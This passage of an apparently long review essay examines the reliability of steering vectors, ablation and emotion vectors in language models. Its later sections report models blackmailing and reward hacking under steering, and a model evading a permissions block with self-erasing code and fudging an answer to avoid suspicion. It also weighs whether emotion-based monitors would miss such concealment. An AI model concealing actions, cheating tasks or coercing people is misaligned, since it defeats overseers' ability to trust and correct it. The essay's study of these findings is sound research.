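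|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In all three families, the trend is positive for some framing pairs and negative for others, the model accounts for a small share of the variance, and framings matter more than items. But the sizes vary a great deal. OLMo-2's reliability is about twenty times Qwen2.5's, and ten framing pairs would bring it to 0.80 without any charitable assumption. Five of the six framing pairs give OLMo-2 a positive trend, so a study of OLMo-2 that used only one pair would usually find a positive trend.

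Estimates like these depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In a separate analysis of seven models from three families, the reliability for comparing families with one framing pair was 0.00002. It rose to 0.640 when Noël added three SmolLM2 models. Noël does not count this as an improvement, because every SmolLM2 model has under 2 billion parameters, so what looks like a difference between families could be a difference in size.

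*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how uncertain reliability estimates can be. It applied the same theory to models' results on four safety benchmarks, each under four scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model). The reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the 0.018 figure, so it is best read as "very low". The claim that new framings help more than new items is better supported, since it held in all three families.

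### Choices that papers leave out

Prompt wording tends to appear in an appendix, but published descriptions leave other choices open. Noël also examined these, including which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and which invisible characters mark the end of a line. Across twelve versions of the calculation, all consistent with the same published description, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, the largest component. During the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of a headline result.

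Emotion vectors are similarly sensitive to the prompts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared vectors found while the model wrote stories about an emotion with vectors found while it read short passages written in advance. Jeong treated a lower average cosine between the vectors for 20 emotions as better, on the view that different emotions should have different directions. Writing gave the lower average in all seven comparisons. For SmolLM2 1.7B, it was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading.

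Jeong tested the significance of this difference on that model only. The reported Cohen's d of 107.5 in favour of writing is not a sensible measure of how large the difference is, because it comes from averages that each leave out one story or passage. These averages share most of their data, so they hardly vary.

A second paper from the same month, Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), asked whether the vectors have the same arrangement. It took the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors, which shows which emotions lie close together, and correlated the resulting tables. When five families of models all read the same passages under one fixed procedure, the correlations between families were 0.74 to 0.92. Changing the procedure within a single model gave much lower ones:

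| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the writing method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers in the model | 0.215 | 0.527 |

So two different models under one procedure agreed far better than one model did under two procedures. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing emotion vectors across papers, although the table probably overstates it. The eight settings changed together, including the number of prompts (five or one) and the number of samples (ten or one), so part of the disagreement may be sampling noise. The paper also describes one of the two versions in that row inconsistently, as an 8-bit model in the text and a 16-bit model in a figure caption. The caption is probably right, because an 8-bit model would make this version identical to one that gave much higher correlations.

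Jeong calls the first row a clean comparison of methods, but the reading and writing procedures also used different layers, token positions and baselines, which are among the eight settings. The high agreement between families could come from the passages rather than from a shared representation of emotion. All the models read the same passages, and those with similar words or topics could produce similar vectors in every model.

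### An average can come from one slice of the data

Steering with different directions can still have similar effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven types of prompt. Some types included the answer, some an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some a few worked examples. Vectors built from the same samples but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. With one prompt type and several hundred samples, resampling gave cosine similarities above 0.99, much as in Noël's experiment.

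Yet all seven types pushed the model towards the intended answers on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that steered well with one type tended to steer well with the rest. These results are useful for changing a model's behaviour but less useful for working out what a vector represents, because two vectors that point in nearly unrelated directions can both pass the same steering test.

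Steering also made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the samples, which the average does not show. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short informal post, explains that the average effect of an intervention can mislead because it depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset. Suppose steering adds 2 points on 60% of the prompts and subtracts 1 point on the other 40%. The average effect is +0.8. Another researcher whose dataset had the same two kinds of prompt in a 30/70 split would measure −0.1. Both measurements would be correct, but "the feature causes the behaviour" would describe neither result well. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* similarly attributes its misleading neuron labels partly to common text collections, which cover only a narrow range of possible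 English sentences.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets of two-option questions. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Part of the variation came from whether the intended answer was option A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No". Steering worked better when the intended answer was B for one dataset about corrigibility, and when it was A for one about self-awareness.

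The models were easier to steer towards some answers than others. An imbalance in the contrast set can't explain this, because the letters and words were balanced when the vectors were built. A balanced test set gives a fair average over the two letters, but the effect may still come mainly from one of them.

Tan and colleagues also reworded the prompts. They took vectors from plain prompts and applied them when the user or system prompt told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Most vectors that had worked on the plain prompts still worked, though usually less well, and for several concepts they failed to carry over. The vectors carried over better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering, since people mostly want to use it to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

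Reporting the effect on each prompt, or at least the share of prompts where the effect went the wrong way, would reveal many of these cases. Fairly identifying which group of prompts is responsible is harder, because trying many ways of dividing the prompts is another form of double dipping unless researchers test the chosen division on new prompts.

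## Does steering or ablation show that the named concept is the cause?

The best argument for interventions is that they measure real causal effects, even when the results are averaged over a lopsided set of prompts. A probe can be accurate because two properties happen to occur together in the test texts. A steering experiment compares two runs with the same prompt and model weights, which differ only in the vector the researcher added. If the output changes by more than random sampling would explain, the vector caused the change, and a correlation in the dataset can't account for it.

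The argument is sound, but it is about the vector, and the vector gets its name from the contrast set. In the formality example the difference of means was $c + m$, the shift from tone plus the shift from medium, so steering adds both:

$$h' = h + \alpha c + \alpha m$$

For a small push, the change in any behaviour score is about $\alpha\,(g \cdot c + g \cdot m)$, where $g$ is the score's sensitivity to each direction. The experiment measures only the sum of these two terms. If $g \cdot c$ were zero, the push would still cause the change, but entirely through the medium.

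*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) applies a condition from the philosopher James Woodward: an intervention is evidence that a variable causes an outcome only if it affects the outcome solely through that variable. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also changes another variable that affects the outcome. Steering with a confounded vector is fat-handed, and testing it on new prompts won't reveal this because the vector introduces the same confound each time.

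### A vector for an answer label

Steering toward a concept can be confounded with steering toward a particular answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was bad at one kind of logic question. The model had to say whether a second sentence followed from the first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). It correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". It answered "entailment" to nearly every question and got none of the 4,957 contradictions right.

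The steering vector was the average activation for 100 contradiction questions that the model answered correctly with the help of worked examples, minus the average for 100 that it got wrong without them. Both sets contained only contradictions, but every right answer was the word "contradiction" and every wrong one was "entailment", so the vector could represent a preference for one word. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound.

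When the vector was added only on contradiction questions, the model got all of them right. Adding it on 500 entailment questions cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and raised the number of wrong "contradiction" answers from 2 to 298. Better logic should have made little difference on the entailment questions, because the model already answered almost all of them correctly.

The timing of the effect is even better evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only during the reasoning had no effect, but adding it only while the model produced the label had the full effect, so the vector changed the label without changing the reasoning that preceded it.

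Yuan and Vlachos also left the activations unchanged and added a constant to the model's score for the preferred label. Accuracy was the same as with steering on their own dataset and three other reasoning benchmarks. This match is limited evidence, because they had chosen the constant to match the effect of steering, and any two methods that make a model repeat the same label will have the same accuracy.

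It is unclear whether weaker steering would do as much damage. According to the text, no strength fixes the contradictions without harming the other answers, but a table shows perfect accuracy at strengths between a sixth and two thirds of the chosen one. The table may cover only contradiction questions. Yuan and Vlachos also infer that the vector points towards the label, without measuring its angle to the directions the model uses to write the two words.

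The same confound can arise in any two-answer task where a model gives the same answer in nearly all its mistakes. A benchmark made up of those mistakes can't expose it, because a model that always gives the other answer scores 100%.

### Rival ethical frameworks

If a vector is specific to one concept, a vector built the same way for a rival concept should have a different effect. Xu and Sun call this the competing-target test. Their rival concepts were Kantian ethics, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare the act brings about.

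They gave three models moral dilemmas with either a neutral instruction to make a decision and give reasons for it, or an instruction to apply one of the two frameworks. For each framework, they computed a vector from the difference in average activations between its instruction and the neutral one. They then steered the models on new dilemmas with the neutral instruction, and Qwen3.5-27B scored every response from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework. They measured how much the scores depended on which vector they had added. To check that the scoring could tell the frameworks apart, they also measured how much the scores depended on which framework the models were instructed to apply.

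These are the results over 32 dilemmas that played no part in building the vectors:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two instructions | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Difference between the two vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Pairs of steered responses that were identical word for word | 5% | 8% | 33% |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

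Telling the model which framework to use changed the scores enormously, and swapping one vector for the other hardly changed them. The cosines suggest why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

If the vectors are equally long and their cosine is $k$, the specific part makes up $(1-k)/2$ of each vector's squared length, which is 5% for a cosine of 0.90 and 7.5% for 0.85. A model instructed to reason like a Kantian is told both to apply an ethical framework and which one to apply. Most of the difference from a neutral instruction comes from the request to apply a framework at all. Xu and Sun checked this by asking for "an ethical framework" without naming one. The resulting shift in activations was close to $s$, and closer to it than the shift from a filler paragraph as long as the framework definitions.

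Comparison with a random vector can't reveal this problem. Suppose a framework vector changes the Kantian score by a general amount $G$, because it makes the model reason about ethics, and by a specific amount $S$. A random vector produces neither change, so subtracting its effect leaves $G + S$, which looks like success even if $S$ is zero. The rival vector also produces $G$, so subtracting its effect removes $G$ from the result.

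Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, did pass the test. Their cosines were only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural length (the length of the average difference before any rescaling), their effects differed by 0.22 to 0.28 on a similar scale, and each vector moved the text towards its own tone.

The main weakness of the experiment is the dose. The largest dose in the main test was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural length. At that dose the vectors sometimes barely moved either score, and two vectors that do very little will look alike. Xu and Sun also tried the natural length and twice that length, on eight dilemmas. The vectors' effects differed by 0.02 to 0.03 at the natural length and by 0.05 to 0.14 at twice it, but four of the six estimates were too uncertain to rule out a useful difference. The 0.14 came from OLMo, where both vectors lowered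 the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more so, and the text had become worse. The claim that the vectors are interchangeable is therefore well supported for weak steering. For stronger steering, it is safer to conclude that their effects are far less specific than those of an instruction.

Ethical reasoning is also hard to grade. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, put the instructions and the vectors it scored in the same categories as the first judge did, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34.

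When asked, the models told Kant from utilitarianism almost perfectly. Steering with the specific direction alone, at several times its natural length, recovered between 25% and 40% of the effect of the instructions before the text deteriorated. The models therefore had information specific to each theory, but it made up only a small part of the vectors named after the theories.

### Other vectors with the same effect

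Conversely, vectors with different names can have the same effect. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Their targeted vector came from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer. They compared it with vectors for three critical roles (sceptic, devil's advocate and judge) from the library that Lu and colleagues had built for *The Assistant Axis* without any data about sycophancy.

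The test had 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion, in logits, and how often it picked that answer. They emphasise the logits, by which the role vectors were 68% as effective as the targeted vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98% as effective on Qwen 3 32B. The other measure reverses the order of the two models:

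| Model | Measure | Targeted vector | Average of three roles | Roles as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Logits | −0.88 | −0.60 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sycophantic answers (points) | −8.9 | −9.2 | 103% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Logits | −1.97 | −1.93 | 98% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Sycophantic answers (points) | −20.9 | −13.0 | 62% |

On both measures, vectors built without reference to sycophancy had most of the targeted vector's effect. Their directions were also quite different from the targeted vector's, with cosine similarities all below 0.17 in absolute value.

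A drop in sycophancy therefore can't show that a vector represents sycophancy, because scepticism, a judicial manner or a general reluctance to answer could also cause the drop. The targeted vector and the sceptic vector could still both be named accurately, since a sceptic does disagree more and the two vectors could reduce agreement in different ways.

The role names did not reliably predict the vectors' effects either. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering towards the scientist and contrarian roles, but in Qwen they reduced it by steering away from them. They left both roles out of the averages. Conformist roles such as peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy, although Qwen already agreed with the user 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

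### Effects that carry the format along

Steering with a vector can have a large effect that includes the right concept, even if the vector also carries the format of the prompts that produced it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Researchers pick the heads by their causal effect. They give the model a prompt with scrambled examples, copy in one head's activation from a prompt with good examples, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. So the heads behind a function vector have passed a causal test before anyone steers with it.

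Opiełka and colleagues built function vectors for seven concepts from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They also built "concept vectors" from attention heads whose activations were similar for the same concept whatever the format. In each of four models, the top-20 lists of heads picked by the two methods had at most four heads in common.

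In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from different types of format, while those from the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. One example shows the consequences. The prompt mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added an antonym vector.

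| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The opening bracket starts an answer in the multiple-choice prompts. A researcher who worked only with open-ended English would have called the first function vector "antonym" and found that it worked very well, but "antonym, answered in the format of these prompts" would be a better name.

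Concept vectors were steadier across formats but usually weaker, and they did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for being similar across these same formats, which partly explains the steadiness. But the steering prompts were new, so the selection doesn't guarantee the results in the table. At least in these models, the heads with the largest causal effect were not the ones that tracked the concept most consistently.

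### Many vectors, one effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that steering cannot single out one vector even in principle. After the steered layer, the rest of the network turns the activation into scores for the next token. For a small push, this part of the network behaves almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix $J$, the Jacobian, which lists how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes:

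$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Suppose there is a direction $v_0$ that the output ignores, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. The same is true of $v + 2v_0$, $v - 5v_0$ and so on, so infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same outputs.

The algebra is simple, but the result depends on two assumptions: the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and the ignored directions exist. A model has far more output scores than numbers in its activation, so $J$ need not ignore any direction completely. The paper argues that only a few directions matter much in practice, but its evidence is that activations from 200 prompts vary along few dimensions, which doesn't show how directions affect the output. Two hundred points can vary in at most 199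 dimensions, so at least 95% of the Llama model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would have looked empty however the model used it.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the directions that have no effect on the output as fixed, when they depend on $J$, which changes from prompt to prompt. To be undetectable, $v_0$ would need to have no effect on the output on every prompt, and there may be few such directions.

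The experiments added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector and used classifiers to score the text for traits such as formality and politeness. The average difference in classifier scores was tiny, with a Cohen's d of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But the added vectors did change the output. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the extra vector moved them by another 40.9. These were therefore not ignored directions in the sense of the proof, but the classifiers barely detected their effects. This is a more practical concern than the theorem because most steering studies judge success with a similar classifier or a language model.

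A steering vector can be meaningful even if many others produce the same behaviour. In the proof, $v + v_0$ works because it contains $v$. All the equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, and the shortest of them consists of that part alone. Steering can therefore identify the effective part of a vector, within the limits of the approximation. It can't show whether the rest of the vector belongs there, and the rest matters when someone uses the vector for anything else.

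### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers use the same direction to detect a behaviour, steer the model towards it, and suppress it by ablation, but a direction that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for formal text and 0 for informal text. The second is 3 for emails and 0 for text messages. The formality of the model's reply depends only on the first number. A contrast set of formal emails, $(1, 3)$, and informal text messages, $(0, 0)$, gives the direction $v = (1, 3)$.

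- **Steering** with $v$ makes the reply exactly as formal as steering with the clean direction $(1, 0)$ would, because the reply's formality ignores the second number.
- **Detection** goes badly wrong. The dot product with $v$ is 1 for a formal text message and 9 for an informal email.
- **Ablation** depends on the test prompts. It turns a formal email from $(1, 3)$ into $(0, 0)$, so the formality disappears. But it turns a formal text message from $(1, 0)$ into $(0.9, -0.3)$, which keeps 90% of the formality.

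Ablation is as vulnerable to circular testing as any probe. If the researcher ablates $v$ on the original contrast set, $v$ looks necessary for formality, but on formal text messages it looks almost irrelevant.

An independent researcher tested how well directions in several open models detected refusal and sycophancy, changed them when added, and reduced them when removed. The directions came from either differences of means or trained probes. Some that detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and changed it when added, failed to reduce it when removed. For refusal in a Llama-3 model, removing either kind of direction lowered the rate. In a Gemma-2 model, removing the difference of means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the probe's direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, by contrast, only removing the difference of means had a clear effect.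 These experiments were small and informal, but they are enough to show that steering results can't substitute for ablation results.

"The feature causes the behaviour" could mean that the feature is sufficient for the behaviour or that it is necessary. Steering tests whether it is sufficient, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Steering along a direction can produce the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it.

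A failed ablation is also hard to interpret, because a model can use a direction constantly even if removing it changes little. Ablating Munigety's name units had little effect on GPT-2 small, probably because other parts of the network carried the same information.

Rewording a prompt can also weaken the effect of ablating a unit, even when the unit still detects the name. Munigety changed "When Mary and John went to the shop" to "After Mary and John arrived at the shop", with similar changes to the rest of the sentence. The name units still responded strongly, but ablating a unit now reduced the margin for its name by 0.42 logits on average, compared with 0.89 before. For the name Sid, the reduction fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

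The units that distinguished their names most sharply tended to have the smallest effects when ablated (correlation −0.56), although with only ten units this could easily be chance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, ranking units by how well they separate a contrast set would be a poor way to find the ones that affect the model's behaviour.

A successful ablation has the same naming problem as successful steering, because removing $c + m$ removes some of the medium as well as some of the tone.

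### Controls for a steering claim

Steering with random directions of equal size shows how much effect any push of that size would have. Kelkar and colleagues compared their vectors with ten random ones at the same strength. On Gemma, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by 0.15 logits on average, far less than the critical-role vectors did. On Qwen, at the targeted vector's strength, they lowered it by 1.10 on average, more than half of the targeted vector's 1.97. Their effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so a comparison with only one random vector could have made the targeted vector look either much better than random or no better at all.

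Random vectors can also shift a model's behaviour in a consistent direction. In the ethics experiment, they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score, so a random vector of the right length would have looked like a weak Kantian vector.

A vector computed from scrambled labels is a stricter control than a random vector. When Yuan and Vlachos scrambled their labels, the resulting vector still changed every "entailment" answer on their contradiction questions to "contradiction", while purely random vectors changed nothing. This is probably because activations vary mostly along a few directions, and one of them separated the two answers here. Even a meaningless average of real activations tends to lie along those directions, and rescaling it to full strength magnifies whatever remains after averaging. A purely random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost always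 nearly perpendicular to those directions.

Steering with a vector for a **rival concept** tests whether the feature's name is right. The rival vector has to be built the same way and applied at the same strength, and the judge has to score every response for both concepts. It also helps to show that the judge can tell the concepts apart, as Xu and Sun did with direct instructions. A non-significant difference is not enough to show that two vectors do the same thing, because a small, noisy experiment can produce one even when their effects differ. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a difference of 1/12 of the scale would matter, then checked whether the upper end of their uncertainty range was below it.

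Measuring outcomes unrelated to the named concept shows what else the vector changes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on two models' activations for these sentences and found the unit most correlated with each label. By the standard correlational measures, most units responded to only one concept. They then steered with each unit and used probes at the final layer to see which concepts changed.

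For a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept was on average about a quarter of the combined effect on all the unrelated ones. The best average ratio for any SAE was 0.84, on a much smaller model. So units that looked specific when the model was reading were not specific when the researchers steered with them. Mueller and colleagues steered very strongly, setting each unit to five times its highest natural value, and weaker steering might have been more specific. They also found that the effect of steering with two units at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two units can therefore have no influence on each other's effects and still both change the same unrelated concept.

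**Dose-response** means measuring the behaviour at several steering strengths, and the measurements only count while the model still writes coherent text. At a strength of 500, the pacifist vector made Qwen keep repeating "the truth that is the truth". In a test with two possible answers, a broken model tends towards picking each one half the time. Qwen normally gave sycophantic answers 84% of the time, so total breakdown would look like an improvement of about 34 points. Kelkar and colleagues flagged such cases and chose each vector's strength mostly on questions outside the test set. Reporting a measure of coherence at every strength would let readers check whether the model had broken down.

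A smooth increase in the behaviour as the steering strength $\alpha$ rises is some evidence that the model isn't breaking down, but little evidence that the vector is named correctly. Raising $\alpha$ scales any confound in the vector by the same factor as the concept, so a vector that represents "email" but is labelled "formality" could also produce a perfectly smooth increase.

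## Do emotion vectors track emotions or situations?

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*. They reported that adding a vector named "desperate" to the activations of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on tasks. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning representations of emotion concepts that shape its behaviour much as emotions shape a person's, whether or not the model feels anything.

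In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, published the same month, Peiris (2026) argued that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. On this view, the "desperate" vector partly tracks a situation such as having few options left, which people tend to describe in emotional language.

### Building the vectors from stories

Anthropic did not release its stories, but it published enough of its method for Hollowell to follow it on a Google model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found much the same arrangement of emotions.

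Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The topics are events such as a delayed flight, an accusation of plagiarism or an eviction notice. Each story follows a character who feels the emotion, and the model was told not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms.

The researchers recorded the model's activations as it read the stories, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Then they subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for each one:

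$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar h_j$$

Here $\bar h_e$ is the average activation over the 1,200 stories about emotion $e$. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels the topic. The ban on synonyms makes it less likely that a vector detects only the emotion's name.

The raw vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To correct for this, the researchers used dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help and neither expresses any feeling. They found the directions along which activations vary most across these dialogues, took enough of them to account for half the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector.

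Neither precaution removes the situation's effect from the vector. The prompt listed "situational context and environmental descriptions" among the ways a story could convey the emotion. In stories about the eviction notice, a desperate tenant will probably have nowhere to go, while a relieved one may have wanted to leave anyway. The topic is the same, but the character's options differ, and they differ in the same way across many topics. If desperation shifts the average activation by $c$ and a lack of options shifts it by $m$, the vector is once again $c + m$.

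The neutral dialogues are of little use for separating emotions from situations. Their prompt ruled out emotionally charged topics, so they probably contain few people in serious trouble. Activations along a direction for "no way out" would vary little across these dialogues, so the cleaning would not remove that direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues warned that incidental details of the stories might partly confound the vectors, and that the stories may favour stereotypical expressions of emotion.

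The researchers also checked the vectors on other text, from four public collections of documents and chats, and found that they responded to passages with fitting emotional content. The "guilty" vector made words like "guilt", "conscience" and "shame" more likely. The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A vector could fail the check on natural text, and a different kind of probe, meant to detect a character's lasting emotional state, did. The researchers attributed this failure to overfitting.

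So the vectors capture something that extends well beyond the stories. But people with no options left are often desperate in ordinary text too, so a vector for desperation would respond to the same passages as a vector for having no options. The news site The Decoder reproduced a chart in which the vectors respond more strongly as a described situation becomes more dangerous, which is what we would expect whether they track emotions or situations.

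### What steering changed

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about assessing consciousness in AI, reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised the rates of blackmail and reward hacking, and adding "calm" lowered both. Reward hacking means meeting a task's literal requirements, for instance by passing its tests, without achieving its purpose. The blackmail experiment used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder reported that this version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering, while the released version rarely does. Adding a "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic.

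Peiris notes that in the reward-hacking results, the model cheated more when researchers added the "desperate" vector, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. It also cheated more when they subtracted the "calm" vector, but then it wrote in capital letters, interrupted itself and announced that it was going to cheat. So a vector can change what the model does without changing its tone, and someone reading the output would not have noticed that the "desperate" vector had been added.

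*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation, which is narrower than the phrase "functional emotions" suggests. They took their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour, but not that it experiences emotions as people do. Peiris does not accept even that the results show the model represents emotion concepts, because a steering effect cannot show that the vector represents one.

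### The case for situations

Peiris suggests that the model represents practical features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone, and that each emotion vector picks up the part of this representation that lies along it. If $s$ is the representation and $v_e$ is the vector for emotion $e$, the probe for that emotion measures only $s \cdot v_e$. No emotion probe can detect a part of $s$ that is orthogonal to all 171 vectors, even if that part drives the behaviour.

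Her evidence comes from the system card (a long safety report) that Anthropic published in April 2026 for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. She reinterprets results from it and from the original paper, and her note contains no new experiments.

Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions during computer tasks more common, while vectors for negative emotions made the model stop and think. A vector for "perfectionist", a character trait, had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoid". Peiris infers that both vectors put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. This is plausible, but the result mainly shows that the effect isn't specific to emotions. Similarly, Kelkar and colleagues' sceptic vector reduced sycophancy, though nobody built it for that purpose.

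As the model kept failing at a task, activation along the "desperate" vector rose. It fell when the model found a way out, even by cheating. In one episode, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" activation rose, fell when the model settled on a trivial interpretation of the problem, and jumped briefly when the model doubted that this interpretation would work. Activation along "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

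Peiris argues that satisfaction over a wrong answer doesn't fit the view that the vectors track emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. This objection is weak, since people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have finished.

Peiris also sees a tension between the two sets of results. Negative emotion seems to protect against destructive actions, yet desperation comes before reward hacking. The emotional reading can explain this, since fear and desperation affect people differently. Peiris replies that a theory in which every emotion has its own effect is hard to falsify. That is fair, but the situational reading is hard to falsify for the same reason, because its proponents can define a new situation for every result.

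The readings from the model's preferred tasks may be her best evidence. They correlated with how arousing the emotions are (0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model) but only weakly and inconsistently with how pleasant they are (−0.14 to 0.22). If the vectors measured enjoyment, the correlation with pleasantness should have been stronger. Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking engagement.

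She first reports, as the other accounts do, that "desperate" steering increased cheating while the tone stayed composed. Later she mistakenly writes that it changed the tone but not the behaviour, and uses this to suggest that steering towards calm might only make a model sound calmer, which the experiment doesn't support.

### The joint test

In the system card, Anthropic reported SAE features but no emotion-vector readings for two episodes of concealment. In one, the model got around a permissions block with code that then erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. The features had names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". For the repeated failures, Anthropic reported emotion-vector readings but no SAE features.

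Peiris proposes using both emotion vectors and SAE features on both the concealment episodes and the failures. If the emotion readings stay flat during concealment while the SAE features are strongly active, the structure that matters lies outside the emotion vectors. For the failures, she would check whether features related to reward hacking become active before "desperate" rises. She also suggests computing the cosines between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which would need no new runs. Anthropic had done this for a feature named "unsafe and risky code". Its closest emotion vectors were negative and high in arousal, but the cosines were only about 0.13.

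The first comparison is useful in practice because it would show whether a monitor based on emotion vectors misses concealment, but it would not show what the "desperate" vector represents when the model cheats on a test. The timing comparison wouldn't settle that either. Even if a feature for failing tests became active first, it could produce something like desperation, which then leads to cheating, just as people tend to notice that they are in trouble before they despair. The SAE feature names are also labels that someone chose, so "strategic manipulation" needs as much checking as "desperate".

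Anthropic does not appear to have published such a test. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding concerns what the model represents about its situation and does not establish what role the emotion vectors play.

### A direction for tasks going badly

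The closest experiment so far is *Breaking Bad* (November 2026), in which Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, compared a direction for a situation with one for an emotion. They had models write 1,774 short narratives about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup, with the task going well or badly. None involved cheating. The instructions banned emotion words and any explicit statement of how the task was going. They then took the difference of means between the two kinds of narrative, cleaned it in the same way as Anthropic's vectors, and called the resulting direction task badness.

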